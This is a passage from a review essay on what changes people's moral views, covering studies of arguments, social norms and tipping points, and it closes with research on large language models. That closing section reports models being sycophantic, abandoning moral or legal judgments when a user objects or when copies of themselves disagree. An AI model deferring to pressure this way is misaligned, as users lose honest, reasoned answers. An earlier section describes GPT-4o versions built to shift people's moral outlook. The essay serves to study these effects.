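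Some of the same researchers then tried pamphlets on animal welfare, which are closer to a pure moral appeal. Haile, Jalil and colleagues (2021), in *Changing Hearts and Plates*, tracked about 200,000 meals at a college and found no long-term effect overall. Within the first semester, men bought slightly less poultry and fish and women slightly less beef, but these differences may be due to chance, because dividing the data by sex, food and period creates many comparisons.

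Mathur, Peacock and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness of a Theory-Informed Documentary to Reduce Consumption of Meat*, show how much results can depend on the outcome measured. They used a 20-minute documentary that combined factory-farm footage with arguments about health, the environment and animal welfare. In one experiment, 300 Americans watched either the documentary or an unrelated talk. Straight afterwards, 68% of those who had seen the documentary intended to eat less meat and other animal products over the next week, compared with 20% of those who had seen the talk.

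In another experiment with the same film, they waited 12 days and then invited people to what looked like an unconnected survey about food. Those who had seen the documentary reported eating only 0.33 ounces a week less than the comparison group, with a 95% interval from 6.1 ounces less to 5.5 ounces more. Their attitudes to animal welfare, health and the environment were not meaningfully different either. A third experiment added pledges, help with setting goals and a reminder email. Of those who saw the film, 60% pledged to cut down on or give up at least one food, but two weeks later the researchers again detected no effect on what people ate. (Only a third of the participants completed that last survey.)

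Participants in the first experiment may have meant what they said and failed to follow through, or they may have given the answer the film was obviously meant to produce. Either way, the 33% of Riverside students who reported pledging to avoid meat for a day and keeping the pledge are weaker evidence than the receipts. The documentary's failure does not contradict the Riverside results, because the students there had a discussion as well as a text. The Riverside study also had records of what students bought, while Mathur and colleagues had to rely on people's memory of a week's meals.

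A recent meta-analysis of attempts to reduce meat consumption, most of which used persuasion, estimated an average effect of about 0.07 SD. This figure is only a rough guide, because Jan (2025), in *Evaluation 2 of "Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products"*, praised the meta-analysis for its openness but criticised its treatment of missing data and its exclusion of small studies.

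### A counterexample to a principle

Classroom studies test the effects of argument, emotion, facts and the presence of other students together. Laboratory experiments can isolate particular kinds of argument. One kind shows people that a principle they hold implies a conclusion they are unwilling to accept.

In *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015) tested whether a dilemma could weaken people's belief in the utilitarian principle that one should do whatever produces the best overall result. Participants strongly endorsed the principle in general terms. They were then given a dilemma in which nearly everyone thinks it would be wrong to follow it. The standard example is a surgeon who could kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. Afterwards, participants agreed with the principle less than before, and the change lasted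 for several hours.

These people kept their judgment of the case and weakened the principle, though nobody told them that they were inconsistent or which belief to give up. They could have kept the principle and concluded that the act was right after all, as some philosophers do. They had to reason to see that the principle and the judgment conflicted, but they relied on intuition to decide which to keep. A few hours is also a short time, and a person can drop an abstract principle without changing any judgment about a practical question.

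### Judging without knowing your own position

Another kind of argument appeals to impartiality. The philosopher John Rawls proposed that fair rules are those people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they would turn out to be. Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, turned this into an exercise. Participants first decided what they would want in a moral problem if they did not know which of the affected people they were, and then judged the ordinary version of the problem.

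In the footbridge dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a sixth off a footbridge into its path. Most people say that pushing is wrong. If you are equally likely to be any of the six, your chance of surviving is 5/6 if someone pushes and 1/6 if nobody does, so a person who only wants to live should prefer the push. Some people change their answer to the original question after seeing this.

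The exercise made people's choices more utilitarian on a philosophical dilemma of this kind, a medical dilemma and a policy for self-driving cars. It also led more people to give real money to the more effective of two charities. In a later study, *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues asked who should get a scarce ventilator during the COVID-19 pandemic. Older participants normally opposed giving priority to younger patients, but favoured it after imagining that they did not know their own age. The first experiment had 414 participants, and a preregistered replication with 1,276 gave the same result.

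These experiments come closer than the classroom studies to isolating reasoning, because the exercise includes no new facts about trolleys or ventilators and no gruesome film. Huang and colleagues also found that the effect was not explained by thinking about probabilities, taking other people's perspectives in general, or anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an answer one has just considered. Participants may still have wanted their second answer to look consistent with their first, but arguments work partly because people want to be consistent.

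The change in answers doesn't show that the new ones are better. Rawls rejected utilitarianism and thought people behind the veil would protect whoever ends up worst off. The trolley calculation favours pushing because it assumes an equal chance of being each person and counts only the odds of survival. Someone who thinks it wrong to use a man to stop a trolley, whatever the odds, can see the exercise as a way of talking people out of a sound judgment.

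### Arguments that use the listener's own values

People usually argue from the values that persuade them. In *From Gulf to Bridge* (2015), the psychologist Matthew Feinberg and the sociologist Robb Willer asked American liberals to write an argument for same-sex marriage that would convince conservatives. Most wrote about fairness, and only 9% appealed to values that conservatives stress more than liberals do, such as loyalty. Conservatives asked to persuade liberals that English should be the official language of the United States were no better at appealing to liberal values.

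Feinberg and Willer tested moral reframing, which means defending a position in terms of the listener's values. Conservatives supported same-sex marriage more after reading that gay couples are proud and patriotic Americans than after reading an argument about fairness. In an earlier experiment, conservatives who read a text about pollution and contamination, which appealed to purity, supported environmental protection about as much as liberals did.

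In *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, Jansson and Strimling (2025) gave 375 Americans moral arguments for a position on each of nine issues. Arguments about care and fairness could sway people of any political outlook, while arguments about authority, loyalty and purity could sway conservatives. The values people endorsed also predicted which arguments would sway them.

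The two teams' results are compatible but have different implications. Feinberg and Willer's experiments suggest that each side can be more persuasive by appealing to the other's moral values. Jansson and Strimling's suggest that conservatives gain less than liberals from appealing to their own values, because a loyalty argument does little to persuade a liberal, while a fairness argument can persuade a conservative. Moral argument theory depends on this asymmetry to explain why opinion tends to drift in a liberal direction. However, the evidence for it comes from only 375 people, who in a real debate would also hear the other side.

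Matching an argument to a listener's values does not make its effect last. In Crabtree and colleagues' study, an AI model matched its arguments for transgender rights to listeners' values, and much of the change in their views soon faded. A reframed message may also contain different facts or seem friendlier, so a stronger effect may not come from the values. Some people will also find it insincere to defend a policy with reasons one does not hold.

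### AI models with a moral theory

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, had two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o argue with people about moral dilemmas. One version reasoned as a deontologist, for whom some acts are wrong whatever their results, and the other as a utilitarian. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas on their own. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the two models, in about 50 exchanges overall, and judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged the same dilemmas alone.

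In half of the dilemmas, a harmful act would do more good than harm overall, so the two theories disagree about it. In the other half, it would not, so both reject it. If *C* is the share of harmful acts that a person rejects when the theories agree, and *I* the share when they conflict, the person's scores are:

utilitarian inclination: *U* = *C* − *I*

deontological inclination: *D* = *I* / (1 − *U*)

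If someone rejects nine of the ten acts when the theories agree and six of the ten when they conflict, her *U* is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and her *D* is 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86. If a conversation with the utilitarian model then leads her to reject only three of the second ten, *U* rises to 0.6 and *D* falls to 0.75. Researchers can tell from the separate scores whether a person has come to care more about results or less about the harmful act itself, which they couldn't tell from a simple count of answers.

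Conversations with each model raised the inclination its arguments supported and left the other roughly unchanged. Straight after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 SD in deontological inclination and 0.98 SD in utilitarian inclination. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73 SD. Lyu and colleagues describe this as slight decay, although about 40% of the deontological difference and a quarter of the utilitarian difference had gone.

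Even the later figures are several times larger than most effects in experiments on contact or canvassing, partly because the researchers tested participants on the same dilemmas they had already discussed. Participants who simply remembered the model's advice on 20 questions, or their own answers, would appear to have changed their moral outlook. New dilemmas in the final session would have distinguished memory from a real change in outlook. Costello and colleagues' AI model changed views on immigration policy far less.

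Lyu and colleagues looked for wider effects in a second experiment, with 274 Americans. After discussing the dilemmas, participants rated 11 proposed policies that the models had not mentioned, including mandatory vaccination, restrictions on guns, freer abortion and the death penalty. The researchers estimate that the deontological model, by raising deontological inclination, made people less willing to vote for each of the 11. Since the proposals come from both left and right, this would be a shift against new policies in general. The utilitarian model had no such effect, perhaps because people who agree that results matter can still disagree about what the results will be.

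These estimates are less certain than the effect on the dilemmas. The researchers calculated them by combining the model's effect on people's inclinations with the link between those inclinations and views on policy. They randomised who talked to which model, but that link cannot be randomised. Religious people, for example, may be both more deontological and more opposed to abortion and assisted dying for reasons that a conversation about trolleys would not change.

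The experiments also had no human persuaders, so they cannot show whether the change in people's views depended on the persuader being an AI model. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people may be less defensive with a machine because they do not suspect it of having an agenda. Having a human read out the same arguments would be a simple test.

### Does reasoning only rationalise?

These experiments contradict a literal reading of Haidt's claim, quoted by Stanley (2019), that "moral reasoning does not cause moral judgment" but usually comes after it. After reading an argument, students condemned something they had not condemned before, and older people reversed their view of who should get a ventilator after a short exercise in impartiality.

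Haidt's full model is harder to refute, because Rachels's article may have worked by triggering a new intuition. A written description of a factory farm is upsetting even without a film. The counterexample experiment also fits his model rather well. The veil-of-ignorance experiments are the hardest to reconcile with it, because Huang and colleagues compared the exercise with others that shared some of its elements and found that the impartial reasoning itself made the difference.

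The evidence on the other side has also weakened. In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) re-examined Haidt's story of a brother and sister who have sex without harm, and found that many people do not believe the assurance that nothing bad will come of it. These people may be wrong about the risks, but when they mention those risks, they are giving a reason they actually hold.

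All these experiments tested moral arguments under conditions that favoured them in some way. The Riverside researchers picked a subject on which opinions were unstable, and few people have a settled position on trolley problems. Haidt's model also predicts that argument will work in such cases. It predicts little movement on politically divided issues, but Jansson and Strimling did find some.

A better test would vary only the logic and keep the facts, emotional content and teacher the same. Half the students would read Rachels's argument, and half would read a version with the same descriptions of farms but a conclusion that did not follow. If both versions changed the same number of minds, the logic would have contributed little.

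## Social norms: court rulings, corrected misperceptions and tipping points

The Riverside students who pledged to avoid meat after a classmate announced a pledge may have come to believe that factory farming was wrong, or they may only have expected their classmates to approve.

A belief about what others approve of can affect what a person says, does and thinks, but it need not affect all three. A man may think women should be free to work outside the home but believe that most of his neighbours disagree. In company he may pretend to agree with them because of social pressure, which the economist Timur Kuran called preference falsification. He may also talk his wife out of taking a job because the neighbours would notice. If he finds out that most of them agree with him, he can start to speak and act differently without changing his own view of women working.

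A neighbour who really does oppose women working may learn at the same moment that he is in the minority. At first he may just say less. Later he may change his mind, because he takes the majority's opinion as a sign that he has missed something, or because people who used to keep quiet now give him their reasons.

### What Saudi husbands believed about each other

In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) studied almost exactly this situation in Riyadh. They recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35, in sessions of about 30 men from the same part of the city. The average man knew half of the others in his session. In an anonymous survey on their phones, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The men also guessed how many others in their session had agreed, and the closest guess won a $20 gift card. The average guess was 63%, so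 the typical man knew that his view was common but underestimated how common.

A randomly chosen half of the men then saw the true figure for their session. Each man chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches Saudi women with employers. The researchers phoned the men again three to five months later.

| Outcome | Not told the true figure | Told the true figure |
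|---|---|---|
| Signed his wife up for the job service | 23% | 32% |
| Wife had applied for a job outside the home | 6% | 16% |
| Wife had interviewed for one | 1% | 6% |
| Wife worked outside the home | 7% | 9% |
| Would sign his wife up for driving lessons | 65% | 76% |
| Average guess of neighbours' support for women working | 44% | 57% |

All the figures except the sign-ups come from the phone survey, which covered 381 husbands. The application percentages represent 31 wives in the informed group and 11 in the other. The difference in employment could easily be chance, and about half of it existed at the start, when 8.9% of wives in the informed group and 7.9% in the other already worked outside the home.

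The job service emailed listings every week, so some wives may have applied because of the listings rather than a change in the perceived norm. But sign-ups rose by 8.5 percentage points and applications by 10.4, so the service would not account for the whole rise in applications even if every extra sign-up had led to one. Both estimates have wide margins of error, however.

The experiment is good evidence that correcting a perceived norm changes behaviour, but it provides almost no evidence about whether doing so changes moral attitudes. Bursztyn and colleagues did not ask the men for their opinions again after the correction, and most of them had already supported women working. Among the 65 opponents, learning the true figure raised sign-ups by an estimated 11 percentage points, but the group is too small to rule out chance. Those men may also have acted against their own opinion to avoid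 looking old-fashioned.

Some of the 87% might have given the answer they thought was acceptable. To check, the researchers ran a list experiment within a national survey of about 1,500 men. In a list experiment, people report how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones, and half of them get a list with the sensitive statement added. If the average was 2.0 without that statement and 2.8 with it, for example, that would mean 80% of people agreed with it. Support for women's work was 80% by this method and 82% when the men were asked directly, so they seem to have answered the anonymous direct question honestly.

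But their agreement may not extend to related questions. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a survey of students at King Saud University, largely replicated the underestimation but found markedly different patterns on questions about how women's work affects the family.

The correction also worked on women. A Saudi survey company offered about 300 female job-seekers a choice between phoning people from home and interviewing them in shopping malls for 20% more pay. Some of the women first read that 82% of young married men support women working. About 33% of this group chose the mall job, compared with 18% of the rest, and 26% turned up for it, compared with 15%.

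### The Supreme Court ruling of 2015

People usually infer their neighbours' opinions from events, such as court rulings. *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage* (Tankard and Paluck, 2017) reports an experiment with 1,673 people, run before the US Supreme Court ruled on same-sex marriage in June 2015. According to ABA Journal's *Supreme Court decision on gay marriage shapes perception of social norms*, participants read an article saying either that the Court would probably rule in favour of same-sex marriage or that it probably would not. Those who read the favourable prediction thought that more Americans supported same-sex marriage, and were themselves more supportive of both same-sex marriage and gay people.

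Tankard and Paluck then followed 1,063 people through the real ruling, with five surveys between March and late July. Right after the ruling, people's estimates of public support and their belief that it would keep growing both jumped. The jump was still there weeks later, according to Princeton University's *Supreme Court Rulings Can Signal a Shift in Societal Norms* (2017), but people's own attitudes did not change.

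Several things could explain why attitudes moved in the experiment but not in the survey. The experiment compared two opposite predictions, so some of the gap between its two groups may come from people who became less supportive after reading that the Court would rule against same-sex marriage. In the survey, many people may have expected the ruling by March, so it may have already influenced their views before the first interview. The last interview was also only four weeks after the ruling, too soon to detect a slow change.

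Something other than the ruling may have changed the perceived norm, since people also saw parades, weddings and a White House lit in rainbow colours. A later case helps to separate these influences. In May 2022 somebody leaked a draft of the Supreme Court's decision to end the constitutional right to abortion. Paluck's research group was already tracking 3,000 people, and Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans’ Views Toward Abortion Change?* reports that these people's estimates of public support for legal abortion rose, although the ruling went the other way. The change was half as large as the one in 2015, and people's own opinions again stayed the same. Protests and angry posts seem to have affected the perceived norm more than the Court did.

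### State laws and the federal ruling

Ofosu and colleagues (2019), in *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced implicit and explicit antigay bias*, reached a different result on attitudes. They used about a million responses collected on the Project Implicit website over 12 years. In the 35 states where same-sex marriage became legal before the federal ruling, bias against gay people was already stable or falling, and it fell roughly twice as fast after legalisation, according to McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S*. In the other 15 states, bias rose immediately after the federal ruling.

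Because the 35 states acted at different times, no single national event can explain the faster decline. But the dates were not random. If states tend to legalise when local opinion is already changing faster, the law may be a result of the change as well as a cause, a possibility that Eric Hehman, the senior researcher, also raised with McGill Reporter. The website also tests different visitors each month. Lee and Mutz instead re-interviewed the same people, and found no sign that legalisation in a state had changed its residents' views.

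These findings conflict less with Tankard and Paluck's than they appear to. If bias was falling by 3% a year and the rate doubled to 6%, bias would be only about 0.2% lower after four weeks than it would otherwise have been. A survey of a thousand people could not detect that difference. A national average can also hide worsening attitudes in 15 states if attitudes improve elsewhere.

People may also care more about some groups' norms than others', and Tankard and Paluck asked about Americans in general. When a state legalises same-sex marriage, its residents may infer that people near them approve, whereas if a federal court overrides their state's ban, they may infer only that outsiders disagree with them. This explanation fits Massachusetts and Iowa less well, because state courts, not voters, brought in same-sex marriage there. Hehman suspects that people in the 15 states saw the ruling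 as a threat to their values. He told Inverse that the increase in bias had probably evened out since, though his data could not explain it. A direct test would ask people in both kinds of state, before and after a ruling, what they think their neighbours believe.

Other evidence suggests that any backlash was limited. The Williams Institute's *The Effect of Same-Sex Marriage Policy on Mass Attitudes* (2016) describes research that compared surveys from before and after marriage laws changed and found no large or lasting negative reaction among the general public. But that research came out in December 2015, too early to cover much of what followed the federal ruling.

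Kreitzer, Hamilton and Tolbert interviewed the same Iowans by telephone before and after the state's supreme court legalised same-sex marriage in 2009. They concluded that the new norm had "pressured some respondents to modify their attitudes". Two interviews cannot show whether such changes lasted. Somebody who feels pressure may also change what they tell an interviewer without changing their opinion.

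### One hundred people in a square

If people hide their views until enough others speak, a small event can bring a large public change. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, showed how with a simple model. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person will. The rule for each step is

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*[*r*(*t*)]

where *r*(*t*) is the number of people already acting and *F* counts everyone whose threshold is at or below that number.

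Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before he or she joins, and the thresholds run from 0 to 99, one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break a window, but nobody would join after seeing only one rioter. The average threshold would rise from 49.50 to 49.51, and the number of rioters would fall from 100 to 1.

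The same arithmetic applies to speaking up. Suppose all 100 people privately hold the same forbidden opinion, and their thresholds are the number of others who must voice it first. With the original thresholds, everyone ends up saying it; with the altered ones, only one person does. Anyone who judged the second crowd by what people said would think only that person held the opinion. Kuran used preference falsification to explain the late Soviet regime, which many people opposed while believing that others supported it. The Saudi experiment avoided the problem by telling men how many people held the opinion, so nobody had to speak up first.

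Real crowds are probably less sensitive to small changes in thresholds than the crowd in the example. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in people's behaviour reduces this sensitivity. In the altered crowd, if one bystander joins on a whim, there are two rioters, so both people with a threshold of 2 join and the riot spreads to everyone.

The model's main weakness is that researchers can rarely observe thresholds in advance. Almost any sudden change fits some set of thresholds, so the model explains why such changes are possible and hard to foresee, but researchers can't use it to tell which opinions are about to shift.

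### Agreeing on a name for a face

Laboratory experiments can set the conditions for a tipping point in advance. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the computer paired people at random and showed both partners a picture of a face. They earned money if they typed the same name for it and lost money if they did not. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who always typed the same alternative name.

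In five groups, confederates made up less than 25% of the members, and on average only 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the other five, confederates made up between 25% and 31%, and most of the other members adopted the new name in every group. One failed group and one successful group differed by only a single confederate.

Centola and colleagues explain this with a model in which people remember their last 12 or so partners and choose the name that would have matched most of them. The chance that at least 7 of the last 12 partners used the new name is about 1.4% if a quarter of all partners use it and about 0.4% if a fifth do. Each person who switches makes the new name more common and the next switch more likely. With enough confederates, switches accumulate faster than people change back.

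This is weaker evidence about moral views than the phrase "tipping point" suggests. The players had no moral objection to calling a face by another name, and they earned more by using the same name as their partners, so they could change what they typed without changing their minds about anything. Someone who opposes abortion loses more by conforming than someone who has to type "Emma" instead of "Lisa". Centola and colleagues note that emotional commitment can add resistance and that 25% is not a universal figure. In their model, a moderate bias towards the old convention only slightly increased the size of the minority needed to overturn it, but moral conviction may be much stronger than that bias.

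A larger experiment, *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, comes a little closer to a real norm, because participants' preferences gradually moved away from the established behaviour while they still had a reason to conform. The researchers describe it as a test of threshold models in their VoxEU summary, *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*. But they assigned the participants' preferences, so this experiment, too, is evidence about when people act on a preference, not about how they form moral preferences.

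### The end of footbinding

For about a thousand years, many Chinese families bent their daughters' toes under the foot and bandaged them tightly to keep the feet tiny. The practice was painful and sometimes fatal. Imperial bans in 1665 and 1847 failed, yet in many places footbinding later disappeared within a generation. Mackie (1996), in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, cites figures from Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Beijing, where the share of females with bound feet fell from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899 and zero in 1919. (These figures presumably describe successive groups of girls, since grown women's feet would not have recovered.)

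Mackie argues that footbinding was a convention of the marriage market. Families believed that a daughter with natural feet would not find a good husband, so even parents who thought the practice useless went along with it. Reformers broke the convention by forming associations whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. Missionaries founded the first in 1874, and a Chinese society founded in 1897 eventually had 300,000 members.

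Suppose that 100 families marry among themselves. A family that stops binding its daughters' feet on its own puts their marriages at risk. If 25 families pledge to stop together, their children can marry each other, and they may all be better off despite having fewer matches to choose from. A family outside the pledge might still do better to keep binding until 40 families have stopped. But if reformers persuade people that binding is harmful and that the rest of the world manages without it, that tipping point might drop to 20. The 25 families that pledged would already exceed it, so every other family would have a reason to stop too.

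In this account, the associations changed expectations, and the education campaign changed opinions. Mackie illustrates the difference with a 1980 survey of Somali university students about female genital cutting, which he thinks is a convention of the same kind. Among the women, 60% thought the practice should end, but 66% planned to have it done to their daughters.

Later research challenges his explanation of how footbinding ended. *Economic correlates of footbinding* (2018) uses interviews with more than 7,000 elderly women from inland, mostly rural China. Girls who did handicraft work such as spinning were more likely to have had bound feet, while knowing about a ban as a girl made no detectable difference. According to earlier research on the same women, footbinding did little for most women's marriage prospects, and it ended even though women still believed it helped. If factory-made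 cloth removed the reason to keep girls sitting at a spinning wheel, the practice could have ended without any change in norms or moral views.

Mackie had already answered an early version of this argument by the anthropologist Hill Gates. He thought the two explanations were compatible, because families weighed a daughter's labour against her marriage, and reformers could have influenced villages indirectly. The newer evidence does not rule that out. It measures bans by whether the girl herself knew of them, although her elders made the decision, and it includes few women from the educated families among whom the movement began. But it does weaken the claim that footbinding ended suddenly across the country. Of the women born before 1943, 57% had had their feet bound at least briefly, and CNN (2017) reports that one researcher met women born as late as the 1940s whose feet had been bound.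 Pledge associations may explain the rapid end of footbinding in the cities better than its slower end in the countryside.

### Changed minds or changed expression?

A norm can reverse more easily if people have changed only what they say and not their minds. Granovetter's simple model lets people join but not leave. Suppose they also leave when fewer others remain than their threshold requires, and all 100 people in the original crowd have joined. If the person with threshold 0 goes home, the person with threshold 99 sees only 98 others and leaves too. The person with threshold 98 then sees 97 and leaves, and so on until the square is empty. Now suppose the 60 people with the lowest thresholds have become convinced and would stay whatever others did. If one of them goes home, the 40 unconvinced people still leave, but the other 59 remain.

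This suggests one explanation for the decline in support for same-sex marriage since 2022. Perceived support jumped in 2015 while private attitudes did not change, so some opponents may have stopped voicing their views. If conservative leaders later made opposition respectable again, those people could have started voicing it again without having changed their minds.

Project Implicit's timed test offers some evidence on whether people changed their views or only what they say publicly, because its results are harder to adjust than an answer to a question. The University of Virginia's *Implicit Bias Against Lesbians, Gays Decreasing Across Demographic Groups* reports that explicit bias fell by 26% between 2006 and 2013 and implicit bias by 13%. One would expect explicit bias to fall more if some people had changed only their public answers, although percentages on the two measures are not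 equivalent. *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes* reports that by 2020 implicit bias had fallen by 65% from its 2007 level, a drop that is hard to explain as politeness.

The recent reversal also seems to reflect more than people becoming candid again. Explicit and implicit bias both rose, whereas only explicit bias should have risen if people had just stopped hiding their views. In an exploratory analysis, Charlesworth and colleagues found that implicit bias began rising first. But the associations that the timed test measures can worsen while someone's view of same-sex marriage stays the same.

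A better test would have been to repeat the Saudi list experiment in the United States every year, alongside the usual direct question about same-sex marriage. If opponents had been hiding their views, the direct question would have shown more support than the list experiment before 2022, and the gap would have shrunk as support fell. If the two measures had fallen together, that would have meant that people were changing their minds.

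## What moves an AI model's moral judgments within a conversation

A direct question does not show whether someone has changed their mind or only their answer. Researchers who study AI models have the same difficulty, but they can ask a model the same question hundreds of times without it remembering the earlier attempts.

A large language model writes one short piece of text at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next piece and picks one, usually with some randomness. If a user asks it to rate from 1 to 7 how acceptable it is to break a promise to prevent serious harm, the model might give 5 a probability of 60% and 6 a probability of 25%. These probabilities are the nearest thing it has to a moral judgment. A user who asks the same question in two separate conversations may get a 5 in one and a 6 in the other, even though the probabilities are the same.

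The probabilities depend on the model's weights and its context. The weights are numbers that training adjusts, and they persist between conversations. The context is the text the model processes: the developer's instructions, the user's messages, the model's own earlier replies and any documents. A user's argument changes only the context, so a model that gives up a position in one conversation will normally hold it again at the start of the next. The two main exceptions are when an assistant saves notes from one conversation and adds them to the context of later ones, and when a developer uses a conversation as training data, which changes the weights.

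### Revising, deferring and being unstable

A model may change its answer because it receives a relevant reason or fact, because the user disagrees with it, or by chance. Changing an answer because the user disagrees is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users whatever the merits of their view.

Chance is the easiest influence to measure, because researchers can repeat the question. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, gave four models 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. When asked three times, GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict every time on 96% of the conflicts, and DeepSeek V3 did so on 87%.

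It takes two tests to tell whether a model has revised its answer because of evidence or deferred to the user. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) proposes that the answer should stay the same when only the pressure changes, and should change when the evidence does. A model that never changed its answer would pass the first test and fail the second. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) describes a practical way to test this on factual questions, using three conditions. In one, the user proposes a wrong answer and asks whether the model is sure. In another, the model gets a reference note with real evidence. In the third, the user presents the same evidence as a personal opinion.

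But a user's opinion can be evidence. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) therefore defines sycophancy on factual questions as moving towards the user's view more than that evidence justifies. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, and the user prefers B. If users are 1.5 times as likely to say B when B is right as when A is right, then by Bayes's rule the new odds are 4/1.5, or about 2.7 to 1. The model should lower its probability for A to about 73%, and lowering it to 40% would count as sycophancy.

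For moral questions, there is no agreed figure to use in place of the 1.5. *BASIL* (2025) proposes measures based on Bayes's rule that do not require a known right answer, but most of the experiments on moral judgment use simpler comparisons.

### Do good reasons work better than bad ones?

Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tested whether nine models could distinguish helpful from misleading pressure. The models answered factual and moral questions with two options each, then answered again after reading that experts or most people favoured one option. The table shows how often strong versions of these nudges changed an answer, including when the moral questions were repeated under two further instructions.

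| Questions | Wrong answers corrected after a helpful nudge | Right answers abandoned after a misleading nudge |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 40.2% | 31.8% |
| Moral | 36.8% | 37.1% |
| Moral, with reasoning before the answer | 51.0% | 50.7% |
| Moral, with an instruction to judge independently | 17.2% | 16.3% |

On moral questions, the models followed nudges toward the right answer and nudges toward the wrong one equally often, which Kim and Flanigan call "directional blindness". An answer counted as right if it matched the label in a standard set of moral questions. Telling the models to judge independently made them follow nudges less often, but no more selectively.

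This is weaker evidence about moral argument than it seems, because the nudges contained only endorsements and no reasons, so the experiment did not compare good reasons with bad ones. The models' first answers to the moral questions also matched the labels only 50.3% of the time, no better than chance. If a model's "right" and "wrong" answers differ only in how someone else labelled them, we would expect nudges to affect both equally. The models were fairly old, and the strongest was GPT-4o.

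Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, used real arguments, though about law. They had four models write arguments for each side of 15 cases on which appeal judges had disagreed. Judge models in 20 set-ups, some using the same models as the writers, then decided the cases after reading one argument per side. If the quality of the argument made no difference, each writer would have won half the time. On average, the stronger writer in a pair won between 58% and 70% of the time, depending on the judge. The strongest writer won between 63% and 91% of the time against the weakest.

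The models therefore responded to some quality of the arguments, which could be their legal substance or their polish. Suttle and Lillis also matched writers against themselves, giving one version a summary of the arguments made in court. That version won more often in all eight match-ups, but only by small margins, so legal substance seems to have some effect.

Swapping the order of the arguments also changed between 11% and 58% of decisions, though some of these changes were due to chance. Without any arguments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual decision 97% of the time in one set-up, so two of its answers to the same case would differ by chance at most about 6% of the time (2 × 0.97 × 0.03). Swapping the order changed 18% of its decisions. It changed 11% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's decisions, which is within the 15% that chance alone could produce.

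Suttle and Lillis also tested whether models defer to users. A model first decided a case without arguments. It then received an argument for the other side, either in a fresh prompt or as a user's reply to its decision. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision in 11% of trials with the fresh prompt and in 55% when the argument came as a reply. The arguments came from the same source and served the same purpose, so most of the difference probably reflects deference to a user who objects. GPT-5.1 did not show this pattern, changing 17% of its decisions with the fresh prompt and 11% when the argument came as a reply.

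### One ally against a majority

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched another in length, after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. People went along with the actors about 32% of the time, but only 5.5% of the time when one other person gave the right answer.

Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, ran a similar experiment with seven models and 78 moral dilemmas. Each model judged a dilemma, read arguments from three copies of itself whose positions the researchers had assigned, and then judged the dilemma again. Wang and Koch counted a model as having abandoned its view if the probability of its original answer was then below 50%.

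| Copies for and against the original answer | Five more capable models | Phi-4 and Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 for, 0 against | 14.5% | 25.9% |
| 2 for, 1 against | 8.7% | 40.2% |
| 1 for, 2 against | 7.3% | 69.1% |
| 0 for, 3 against | 41.5% | 91.5% |

Having a single ally cut switching among the more capable models from 41.5% to 7.3%, similar to Asch's result with people. The two weaker models mostly followed the majority even with an ally.

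The ally replaced an opponent, so the model faced two critics instead of three. The ally also argued for the model's original view, which nobody did when all three were opposed. Either change could explain part of the drop. The 14.5% in the first row is also a reason for caution, since nobody had disagreed with those models. Some of them may have been unstable, and others may have given their original answer a probability below 50% from the start.

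Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, found no such benefit from an ally. They asked 12 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) questions with a known answer and showed them a wrong answer from seven supposed participants. When those participants belonged to the model's own group, the model adopted the wrong answer 16.7% of the time. Adding a correct ally from the same group barely changed the rate (16.4%), and adding one from another group raised it to 21.4%.

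These participants gave answers without arguments, and the questions were about facts and logic, so the two experiments do not directly conflict. The ally's argument may have helped the models in the moral experiment more than its vote did. Researchers could test this by repeating that experiment with votes but no arguments.

### Are newer models steadier?

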